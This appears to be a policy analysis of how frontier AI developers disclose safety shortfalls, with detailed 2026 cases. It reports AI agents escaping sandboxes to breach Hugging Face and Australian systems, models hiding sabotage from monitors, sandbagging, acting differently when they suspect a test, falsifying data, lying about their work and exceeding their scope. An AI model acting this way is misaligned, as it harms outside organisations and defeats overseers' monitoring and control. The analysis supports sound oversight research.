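The best-known evidence that publication changes behaviour comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose, customers took more notice of hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the improvement in health, which suggests that restaurants also became cleaner.

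Jin and Leslie compared monthly hospital admissions by postal area and type of illness before and after the grades appeared. They wrote in the magazine *Choices* that admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, and that the estimate differed from zero with 99% confidence. *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations* (2005) covered a longer period, 1993 to 2000, used the rest of California as a comparison, and estimated a fall of about 13%.

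*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the 20% result did not hold with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Their criticism also casts doubt on the 2005 study, which also compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state.

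Food Safety Magazine reported on two later studies, partly funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that compared health departments across the country. Places that posted inspection scores or used letter grades had fewer outbreaks. These studies don't rely on one county and one outbreak, but departments that post grades may also inspect restaurants more carefully, which could explain the difference. There is some evidence that grades make restaurants safer, but it is much weaker than the famous 20% figure suggests.

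Even if grades work well for restaurants, AI lacks much of what would make them work. A government inspector decides a restaurant's grade, and diners who see a bad one can eat elsewhere. A frontier AI developer mostly grades itself, its customers have few alternatives, and many of the people at risk are not its customers.

Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to learn from experience whether disclosure is preventing them. Economists have argued for two decades about a 20% change in hospital admissions, even though admissions happen constantly. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a 20% reduction in that chance lengthens the average wait from 100 years to 125.

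### Boards that can stop a release

An AI developer's board is in a better position to act than the developer's customers. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can complain to it directly about access or redactions.

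This is the most promising arrangement in the November agreements because the full evidence reaches people who can stop a release. It works without publication, but the public still could not judge whether the committee had done its job without knowing what it decided. Few developers describe anything comparable. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

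### Acting before the harm

Suppose the company in the running example releases its model on the day it publishes its 3,000 clean tests. Outside researchers read the disclosure and start running the missing 27,000 tasks at 1,000 a day, while customers give the model a million tasks a day. The researchers will need 27 days. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the model will have failed customers about 27,000 times by then.

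Researchers would probably identify a bad model before the 27 days were over, but customers would experience serious failures first. Customers run 1,000 tasks for every task the researchers run, so whatever the true failure rate, they can expect about 1,000 serious failures for each one the researchers find. Limiting the release to 10,000 tasks a day would reduce that number to 10. Publishing the results and waiting 27 days before release would reduce it to zero.

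A developer that relies on outsiders to correct a shortfall has a strong reason to delay release until they have done so. If they are likely to find the problem within a month, waiting a month gets the benefit of their work without the harm. If they are unlikely to find it at all, the prospect of correction is not a good reason to release. The argument for releasing first is strongest when a fault appears only in widespread use and the damage can be repaired, as when a model deletes the files of a programmer who keeps backups. It is weakest when a failure could lead to the release of a pathogen, because the first failure may be catastrophic.

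Outside institutions are often much slower than the researchers in this example. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the July attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit may change how OpenAI behaves in future, but it came four months after the attack, too late to protect Hugging Face.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to defend for a danger that users could avoid if they knew about it, such as a model that deletes files. A fixed deadline would help in both cases, because a developer could not postpone publication by leaving the problem unfixed.

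### Changing course

The developer already knew about the shortfall when it decided to release the model, so publishing it gives the developer no reason to change its mind. Someone has to add new information or make continuing worse for the developer. METR and Redwood added information, and OpenAI patched the flaws they found. But a patch costs far less than withdrawing a successful product, so a developer that willingly patches flaws may still resist withdrawing the model.

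A developer can also close the gap by lowering the standard. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell a weaker promise from a sensible update unless the company records and explains its changes. Public criticism of shortfalls could encourage companies to weaken their standards, since they would then have fewer shortfalls to report.

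Disclosure may also lead to more unsafe releases instead of a correction. Several of the 12 companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so a developer that announces a release below its own standard gives its rivals the evidence they need to lower their own requirements.

A developer could make correction more likely by announcing in advance what would make it withdraw the model. In the running example, the company might promise to withdraw it if outside researchers found three serious failures in their first 10,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would trigger the rule 99.7% of the time. A model exactly at the standard's limit of 1 in 10,000 would trigger it only 8% of the time, so the company would have little risk of withdrawing a model that met the standard. But a model that fails at twice the permitted rate would trigger it only 32%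 of the time. To catch that model reliably, the researchers would need to run many more tests, and the company would have to keep the release small until they finished.

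## Models released or withheld after a published shortfall

A developer that hasn't said in advance what would make it withdraw a model has to decide case by case how a shortfall should affect a release. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions in 2025 and 2026. They applied stricter safeguards to models whose abilities they were unsure about and limited some dangerous functions to selected users. OpenAI also released one model despite a weakness for which it offered little besides disclosure, and cancelled the release of another.

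| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in question | Anthropic's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment |
| What was missing or uncertain | Evidence that the model was below the threshold | In August, evidence that it was below the threshold; at release, confidence that monitors would catch misbehaviour | Honesty about its own actions, and asking before exceeding its instructions |
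| When the company published | At release, May 2025 | 7 August, 1 September and 3 September 2026 | On cancelling the release, 28 September 2026 |
| Who got the model | The public, under ASL-3 protections | The public, with advanced cyber work limited to testers | No public release |
| What happened next | Nine months of research left the question open | OpenAI added caveats to its safety report on 9 September | OpenAI kept the underlying model for more training |

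If a model would have been just as safe had the company made the same decision but published nothing, something other than the disclosure protected people.

### Applying the stricter rules when in doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, as its policy then required, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have paid for filters and security it didn't need, but releasing the model without them could have helped someone build a weapon if the model had crossed the threshold.

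Anthropic's rule made the release safer, and the protections would have worked equally well if the company had not published its doubts. Publishing them was still useful because it let outsiders see that the company had followed the rule.

OpenAI handled Astra similarly in August 2026, but told the public unusually quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI named the threshold, explained that its tests were still preliminary, and said it would isolate its test environments, encrypt the model's weights, and monitor Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls.

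This was a good disclosure by most important measures. It identified the requirement and the gap, and it came almost four weeks before the release. It may also have made it harder for OpenAI to quietly decide that Astra was only High, though nobody outside the company can check that.

Even so, disclosure was not OpenAI's reason for continuing to work on the model. OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards because its framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework was not the only influence, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of the company's safety work partly to the Hugging Face attack, which had happened only weeks earlier. A developer that has just had an accident may follow its own rules more carefully than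 usual.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The evidence of Astra's hacking ability was strong but mixed. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers during training, because in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor,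 GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

Irregular, an outside tester, got a less dramatic result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target, according to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. OpenAI could have used this to argue that Astra was still only High. It instead chose the classification with stricter requirements, as a developer that bears the burden of proof should.

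OpenAI announced the classification on 1 September. In the same post, it said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that it would publish the details of its testing at launch. It launched Astra two days later, so outsiders had little time to object and lacked the evidence they needed to do it well. The August announcement gave people time to react to Astra's abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI and its testing partners had a comparable chance to examine the safeguards.

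### Keeping the strongest cyber functions for testers

OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

This kind of limited deployment restricts what users may ask for but leaves the ability in the model. Everyone else gets a version of Astra that OpenAI has trained to refuse dangerous cyber requests, with automatic filters around it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰).

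The real figure would be lower for an attacker who also had to evade the filters and account flagging. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* concludes that a determined attacker will defeat the model's refusals, so the defence depends on safeguards outside the model to catch him. OpenAI believed these layers together met its standard, but outsiders can't check this without a number for either the permitted risk or the layers' combined strength.

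On cybersecurity, OpenAI claimed that its safeguards and restrictions had closed the safety gap, not that disclosing the gap excused it. The restrictions would reduce the risk even if nobody knew about them. They also had a downside for OpenAI, which warned customers that the checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic accepted a similar downside when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026.

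### A released model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also released Astra with a weakness it had not fixed. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. A monitor is usually another AI model that checks what the first one writes and does for misbehaviour. Monitors work much better when the chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

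OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full safety report, describes a test in which the company gave its models problems along with unrelated instructions about how to write their reasoning. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question, and Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk but still answered correctly.

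OpenAI also told Astra to hide misbehaviour. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without alerting monitors designed to catch this. When OpenAI had it sabotage a reconstruction of the company's own systems, it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that would have paged the security team. However, monitors with access to the model's actions caught far more than those with access only to its reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

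Two days before the release, OpenAI wrote that a model with Astra's abilities needed safeguards able to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions the model took on its own. Monitoring is a large part of those safeguards, but the company never published a minimum level of monitorability. Astra could therefore become harder to monitor without falling short of any stated standard.

OpenAI said it was "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public" because its tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. It added that the worrying findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. That is only partly reassuring, since Astra's chain of thought was also less informative in ordinary tests without that instruction, mostly because the model wrote less.

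This is the closest OpenAI came to answering a gap with disclosure alone. It extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, which took significant computing power, but monitoring was the safeguard that had become less reliable. OpenAI responded to the loss of reliability itself with an honest description, a comparison with Sol, and a promise not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that models were aligned. It gave no figure for the limit and said it would share more in the coming months.

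Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos 5.2 may belong in the same group. The company published its doubts about whether the model had reached the threshold for automating AI research but did not change the model's classification. When it was uncertain about Opus 4, it had applied the stricter rules. It is unclear whether Anthropic added any safeguards to Mythos 5.2 because of its doubts, so this grouping is tentative.

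### Whether better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring

Good behaviour and monitorability are linked, because researchers rely mainly on a model's chain of thought to find out whether it behaves well only because it has noticed a test. Astra's chain of thought had become a worse guide to this. OpenAI wrongly treats the two as separate protections, so that more of one can make up for less of the other.

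The largest test used 54,218 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The company replayed each task up to the last step and let Astra or Sol finish it, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from reaching a live product. In another, it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

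Astra's rate of serious flags was therefore about half of Sol's, but would still produce roughly 630 a day at a million tasks a day. Neither model did anything the monitor judged to be part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule for clean tests, 54,218 tasks with no such plan give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such plans, provided that the monitor would have recognised one and that the model behaves the same way in real use.

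In 9.6% of these tasks, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, and Sol did so in 2.8%. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had written this, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is the company's best evidence that the improvement is real. But the comparison may still include tasks in which a model recognised the test without writing so, and Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

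OpenAI gave the models hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed a forbidden system nearby, recreating the temptation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol attacked the forbidden system in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls this result worse news than a smaller improvement would have been. A sudden drop to zero when the model would certainly be caught is what one would expect from a model that has learned to tell when it is being watched. Isaac King objected that a critic who treats every possible result as bad news is not responding to evidence.

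Both have a point. Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that the model is reckless, a 40% chance that it is well behaved, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. A reckless model would almost certainly fall into the trap at least once, and the other two kinds never would. After a perfect score, the chance that the model is well behaved rises from 40% to about 80%. King is right that this is good news. But the chance that the model hides its misbehaviour also doubles, from 10% to about 20%, and monitors are needed to catch that kind of misbehaviour. A release that offers a perfect score to make up for weaker monitoring is therefore relying on a result that does nothing to rule out this danger.

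The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside tester, simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases inventing identities to deceive software developers. With a clearer prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI couldn't tell how much of this behaviour was due to Astra suspecting that the setting was fake. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation.

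Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning included the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

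OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings in its own report on launch day. They support the modest claim that Astra is less reckless than Sol at everyday work, but they don't show that OpenAI can safely weaken its monitoring. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the report to explain that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. That caveat applies to its reason for releasing Astra.

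Customers may instead have read OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The safety report supports a comparison with OpenAI's own earlier model. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* points out that the company could not have run the same tests on its competitors' models, so it could not know whether Astra was better aligned than all of them. A company can fully disclose a weakness in a long technical document and still leave most of its customers with the wrong impression.

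### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month later. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, according to passages quoted on the blog thezvi. Jain said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization, as it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

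OpenAI withheld the model because of its own test results and planned to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning. It told the public after making that decision, so disclosure played no part in justifying it.

The standard the model failed is less clear. Jain compared it with its predecessor, and in the published quotations she gave neither scores nor a pass mark. If OpenAI's rule was that a new model must not be worse aligned than the last one, it would prevent gradual decline without requiring agreement on an acceptable level of deception. But it would also let a poorly aligned model pass if its predecessor was worse. When the previous model attacks a forbidden system in 56% of tests, a new one that did so in 30% would count as progress.

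OpenAI also did not apply a ban on any decline in safety to everything it measured. It released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than Sol, with an explanation, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. The different treatment may be justified, since deception harms users directly while lower monitorability only makes harm harder to notice, although harm that is harder to notice can also last longer. OpenAI has not published a rule that draws this distinction.

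Sam Altman told CNBC that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, since few customers want an assistant that lies about its work, and OpenAI already had a flagship model less than a month old to sell them. The company also released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will withhold a model when safety and commercial interest both favor doing so, but not what it would do with a model that customers loved and only its safety researchers distrusted.

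Critics could still use the announcement if OpenAI later releases a model that is more deceptive than its predecessor. They could ask why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but released the new one, though their case would be much stronger if they knew the scores.

### David Robinson's resignation

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He was also the lead writer of the Astra report, according to the blog thezvi. He resigned around the beginning of October 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

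OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. Robinson argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of the OpenAI colleagues he had met had experience keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

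He also asked for new science before anyone builds much more capable models. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as wanting assurance that such models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking". In a later interview he called alignment a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, however many resources a company devotes to it. If he is right, OpenAI's case for releasing Astra is weaker than it looks, because the company offered evidence of alignment to make up for lost monitorability.

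Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. He said it was also strengthening the security of its research environments, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, days before the essay appeared, supports this reply. The training pause after the Hugging Face attack fits Robinson's account better, because OpenAI slowed down only after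 its models had harmed another company.

In the published accounts of his essay, Robinson criticises the quality of the work described in OpenAI's safety reports, but does not claim that the reports were false or that OpenAI broke its framework by releasing a particular model. This distinction matters to any developer that hopes to justify a release by being honest about it, because an accurate report can describe careless work. The criticism is one former employee's judgement, but he had read the evidence behind 12 launches. According to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until his own resignation, agreed with the core of Robinson's criticism. He wrote that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

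Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI until 2024, regrets helping to popularise iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping and teaches nobody anything. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the approach as a massive success. He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous for iterative deployment, the industry will have learned that this way too.

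Under Brundage's distinction, a practical test for a disclosed weakness is whether releasing the model would teach the developer something it could not learn beforehand. Astra partly passes, because customers use the model in ways that OpenAI's staff would never think of, and the company monitors the model's tool use. But OpenAI had measured the loss of monitorability before launch and was still investigating its causes, which it could have continued to do on its own computers. A public launch is also a poor way to study misbehaviour that the monitors have become more likely to miss.

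## Testing and internal use below the standard

OpenAI could have kept investigating Astra's weaker monitorability without releasing the model, but it would still have needed to run the model. Developers get most of the evidence for a safety case by running the model, so nobody could meet a standard that forbade running it until that evidence existed.

The company with 3,000 clean tests needs to run another 27,000. If its model fails once in 1,000 tasks, these tests will produce about 27 serious failures, and the company will learn that the model isn't fit for release. If it released the model first, its customers could experience about 1,000 serious failures every day. The testing is easier to justify because it is small and temporary, and provides the evidence the company needs to decide whether to release the model. But this justification depends on the failures staying inside the company's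 test environment.

### When missing evidence justifies a test

This argument works only if the test can close the gap. More tests help a developer that has too little evidence, but do little for one that already knows its model deceives people, as OpenAI knew about GPT-6.1 Astra. Test results are also weaker evidence than they seem if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Using the model counts as testing only if the developer can say in advance which results would let it proceed and which would make it stop.

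The containment must also work if the claim under test is false. A developer that doesn't know whether its model obeys instructions can't contain it by telling it to stay off the internet. OpenAI said in its November 2026 account of its procedures that it runs models in sandboxes (closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach) because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research.

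Sandboxes are less reassuring when the test measures hacking ability. In August OpenAI needed to find out whether Astra could break through strong computer security, which was also what contained it. A developer that relies on a sandbox in such a test is assuming that the model can't break out, which is part of what the test is meant to establish. It can partly avoid this problem by testing weaker versions first, or by cutting the test environment off from the internet so that the model has fewer ways out. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models attack the containment to find holes.

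Finally, the test must not put outsiders at risk. Unlike the developer's staff, an outside organisation does not know about the test and cannot stop it, and may not notice that a model has reached its computers.

### Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

The test that led to the Hugging Face attack met neither of the last two conditions. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they found an unintended route to the internet. The containment therefore depended on the agents not being good enough at the skill OpenAI was testing.

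OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and had access until 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It still did not know who was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

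OpenAI did not connect its own investigation to the breach at Hugging Face until 20 July. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in that investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the breach (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The next day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI later concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. But OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools. In this respect, its public products had better protection than its experiments with less proven models.

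Anthropic's containment failed after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left some test machines with a live internet connection, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing until it told them.

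Three cases in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 47,000. A standard of one failure per 10,000 runs would have allowed about 14 such cases. A developer that runs this many tests therefore can't rely on a low failure rate to protect outsiders.

OpenAI's agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The column doesn't date the breach or OpenAI's discovery of it, but it includes the case among incidents that came to light between July and October, so the breach probably happened by early August.

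| Developer and organisation affected | Harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 9 days until OpenAI made the connection, 10 until it told the public |
| OpenAI, Services Australia | Probably by early August 2026 | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police (a fabricated tip) | 18 July 2026 | 72 days until anyone detected it |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | About four months until Google confirmed it |

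The columnist counts more than 80 incidents in which agents probably took unauthorised actions. About half affected outside parties, none of which were training or testing the agents involved.

### What a warning before the tests could have changed

Suppose OpenAI had announced on 7 July that its agents were practising attacks and that it could not guarantee they would stay contained. Hugging Face would have had no particular reason to think it was the target, and no way to refuse the risk. The warning would have helped mainly after the attack, when Hugging Face would have known whom to ask. That might have saved it several days of uncertainty, but it would not have prevented the breach.

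A promise to notify affected organisations quickly would have helped Services Australia more. Organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar, so notice after 84 days leaves less than a week to save the evidence. A developer can keep such a promise only if it notices the breach itself, and in the Philadelphia case nobody noticed the breach for more than two months.

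Private disclosure before the test would probably have been the most useful. An outside engineer who had seen the test environment's design might have found the route to the internet, and OpenAI could have closed it before the agents found it. The engineer would have needed enough time to look and the authority to delay the test.

OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August, before the model's release but after some testing had already taken place. A White House official told Axios that the company had also voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the model. Outsiders benefited mainly from the steps OpenAI took alongside the warning. On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

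Disclosure afterwards also left a gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the following week, when OpenAI had still not connected the attack with its own models.

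### Pauses and safety cases for training

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

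Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but said the attack had underscored how urgent they were.

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This is a sensible way around the circularity, because evidence from a less dangerous run helps OpenAI decide whether to start a more dangerous one. It works less well if a larger run produces abilities that the smaller ones gave no sign of, and OpenAI expects new complexity to emerge at each level of capability.

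On 20 September a research model in training got past the network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This time OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

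OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its newer monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September incident is better evidence of how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI didn't know in advance what the system would have to catch. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

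OpenAI published its guidelines for frontier training on 29 September, while this pause was still in force. Under the guidelines, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders should review the safety case for each run, and any of them should be able to veto it. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

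Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than a majority vote would. If each of three leaders had an independent 50% chance of spotting a dangerous run, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The real figure would be lower, because they would all read the same document and work for the same company.

OpenAI still treats a full safety case as an aspiration. According to The Indian Express, it acknowledges that AI's emerging complexity would make it hard to produce one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. This is candid, but if a full safety case is only an aspiration, a run with an incomplete one doesn't fall below the standard, and OpenAI needs no exception clause to start it. Unpredictable abilities are also a reason for stronger containment, since the developer doesn't know what it will have to contain.

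After training, a model goes through the safety reviews that OpenAI described in November. Before each wider use, the company considers whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during research, and more on alignment and system-level controls later. The research stage therefore has to produce good evidence of alignment, or the company will let the model out of the sandbox without having shown that it is aligned. OpenAI writes in the post that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which does not commit the group to reviewing each one.

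### Federal advice on starting and resuming a run

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. Their document uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directed agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov.

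Developers should assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, although one assessment may cover several runs. They should start or resume this work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They should also design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. This assumption is right for testing an unproven model, because containment then doesn't depend on the model behaving well or lacking skill.

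The agencies ask for more after an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the developer should check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before it restarts the agents. The developer should also verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it as OpenAI did, and record the decision to resume and the remaining risk it accepted.

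That record would resemble a written exception in which leaders accept a stated risk for a specified run. But the practices, as these accounts describe them, include no figure for acceptable risk, so ambitious leaders could accept a risk that cautious ones would reject. The agencies recommend independent auditors, who would help if they reported before the leaders decided.

The agencies' notification practices mostly protect people after harm has occurred. Under them, developers should tell organisations whose systems the agents compromised, including any that were not the final target, and, where appropriate, share details with the public as early as feasible. Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

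### Employees using an unproven model

Developers can justify testing a model before they know it meets the safety standard, because they need the test to find out. That reason doesn't justify internal deployment. Employees use the model for work such as writing code or analysing data, and what they learn about its safety is a by-product. They also give it much more access than a contained test would. OpenAI's employees, for example, can let an internal model use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure.

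Suppose the company in the running example has 2,000 employees who each give the model 50 tasks a day. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would fail seriously about 100 times a day, ten times as often as in a limited public deployment of 10,000 tasks a day. Some of those failures could damage the company's own security or the training of its next model.

Outsiders may not know that a model used only inside a company exists. According to CyberScoop, the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended for public use. A rule requiring disclosure at release would never have applied to it.

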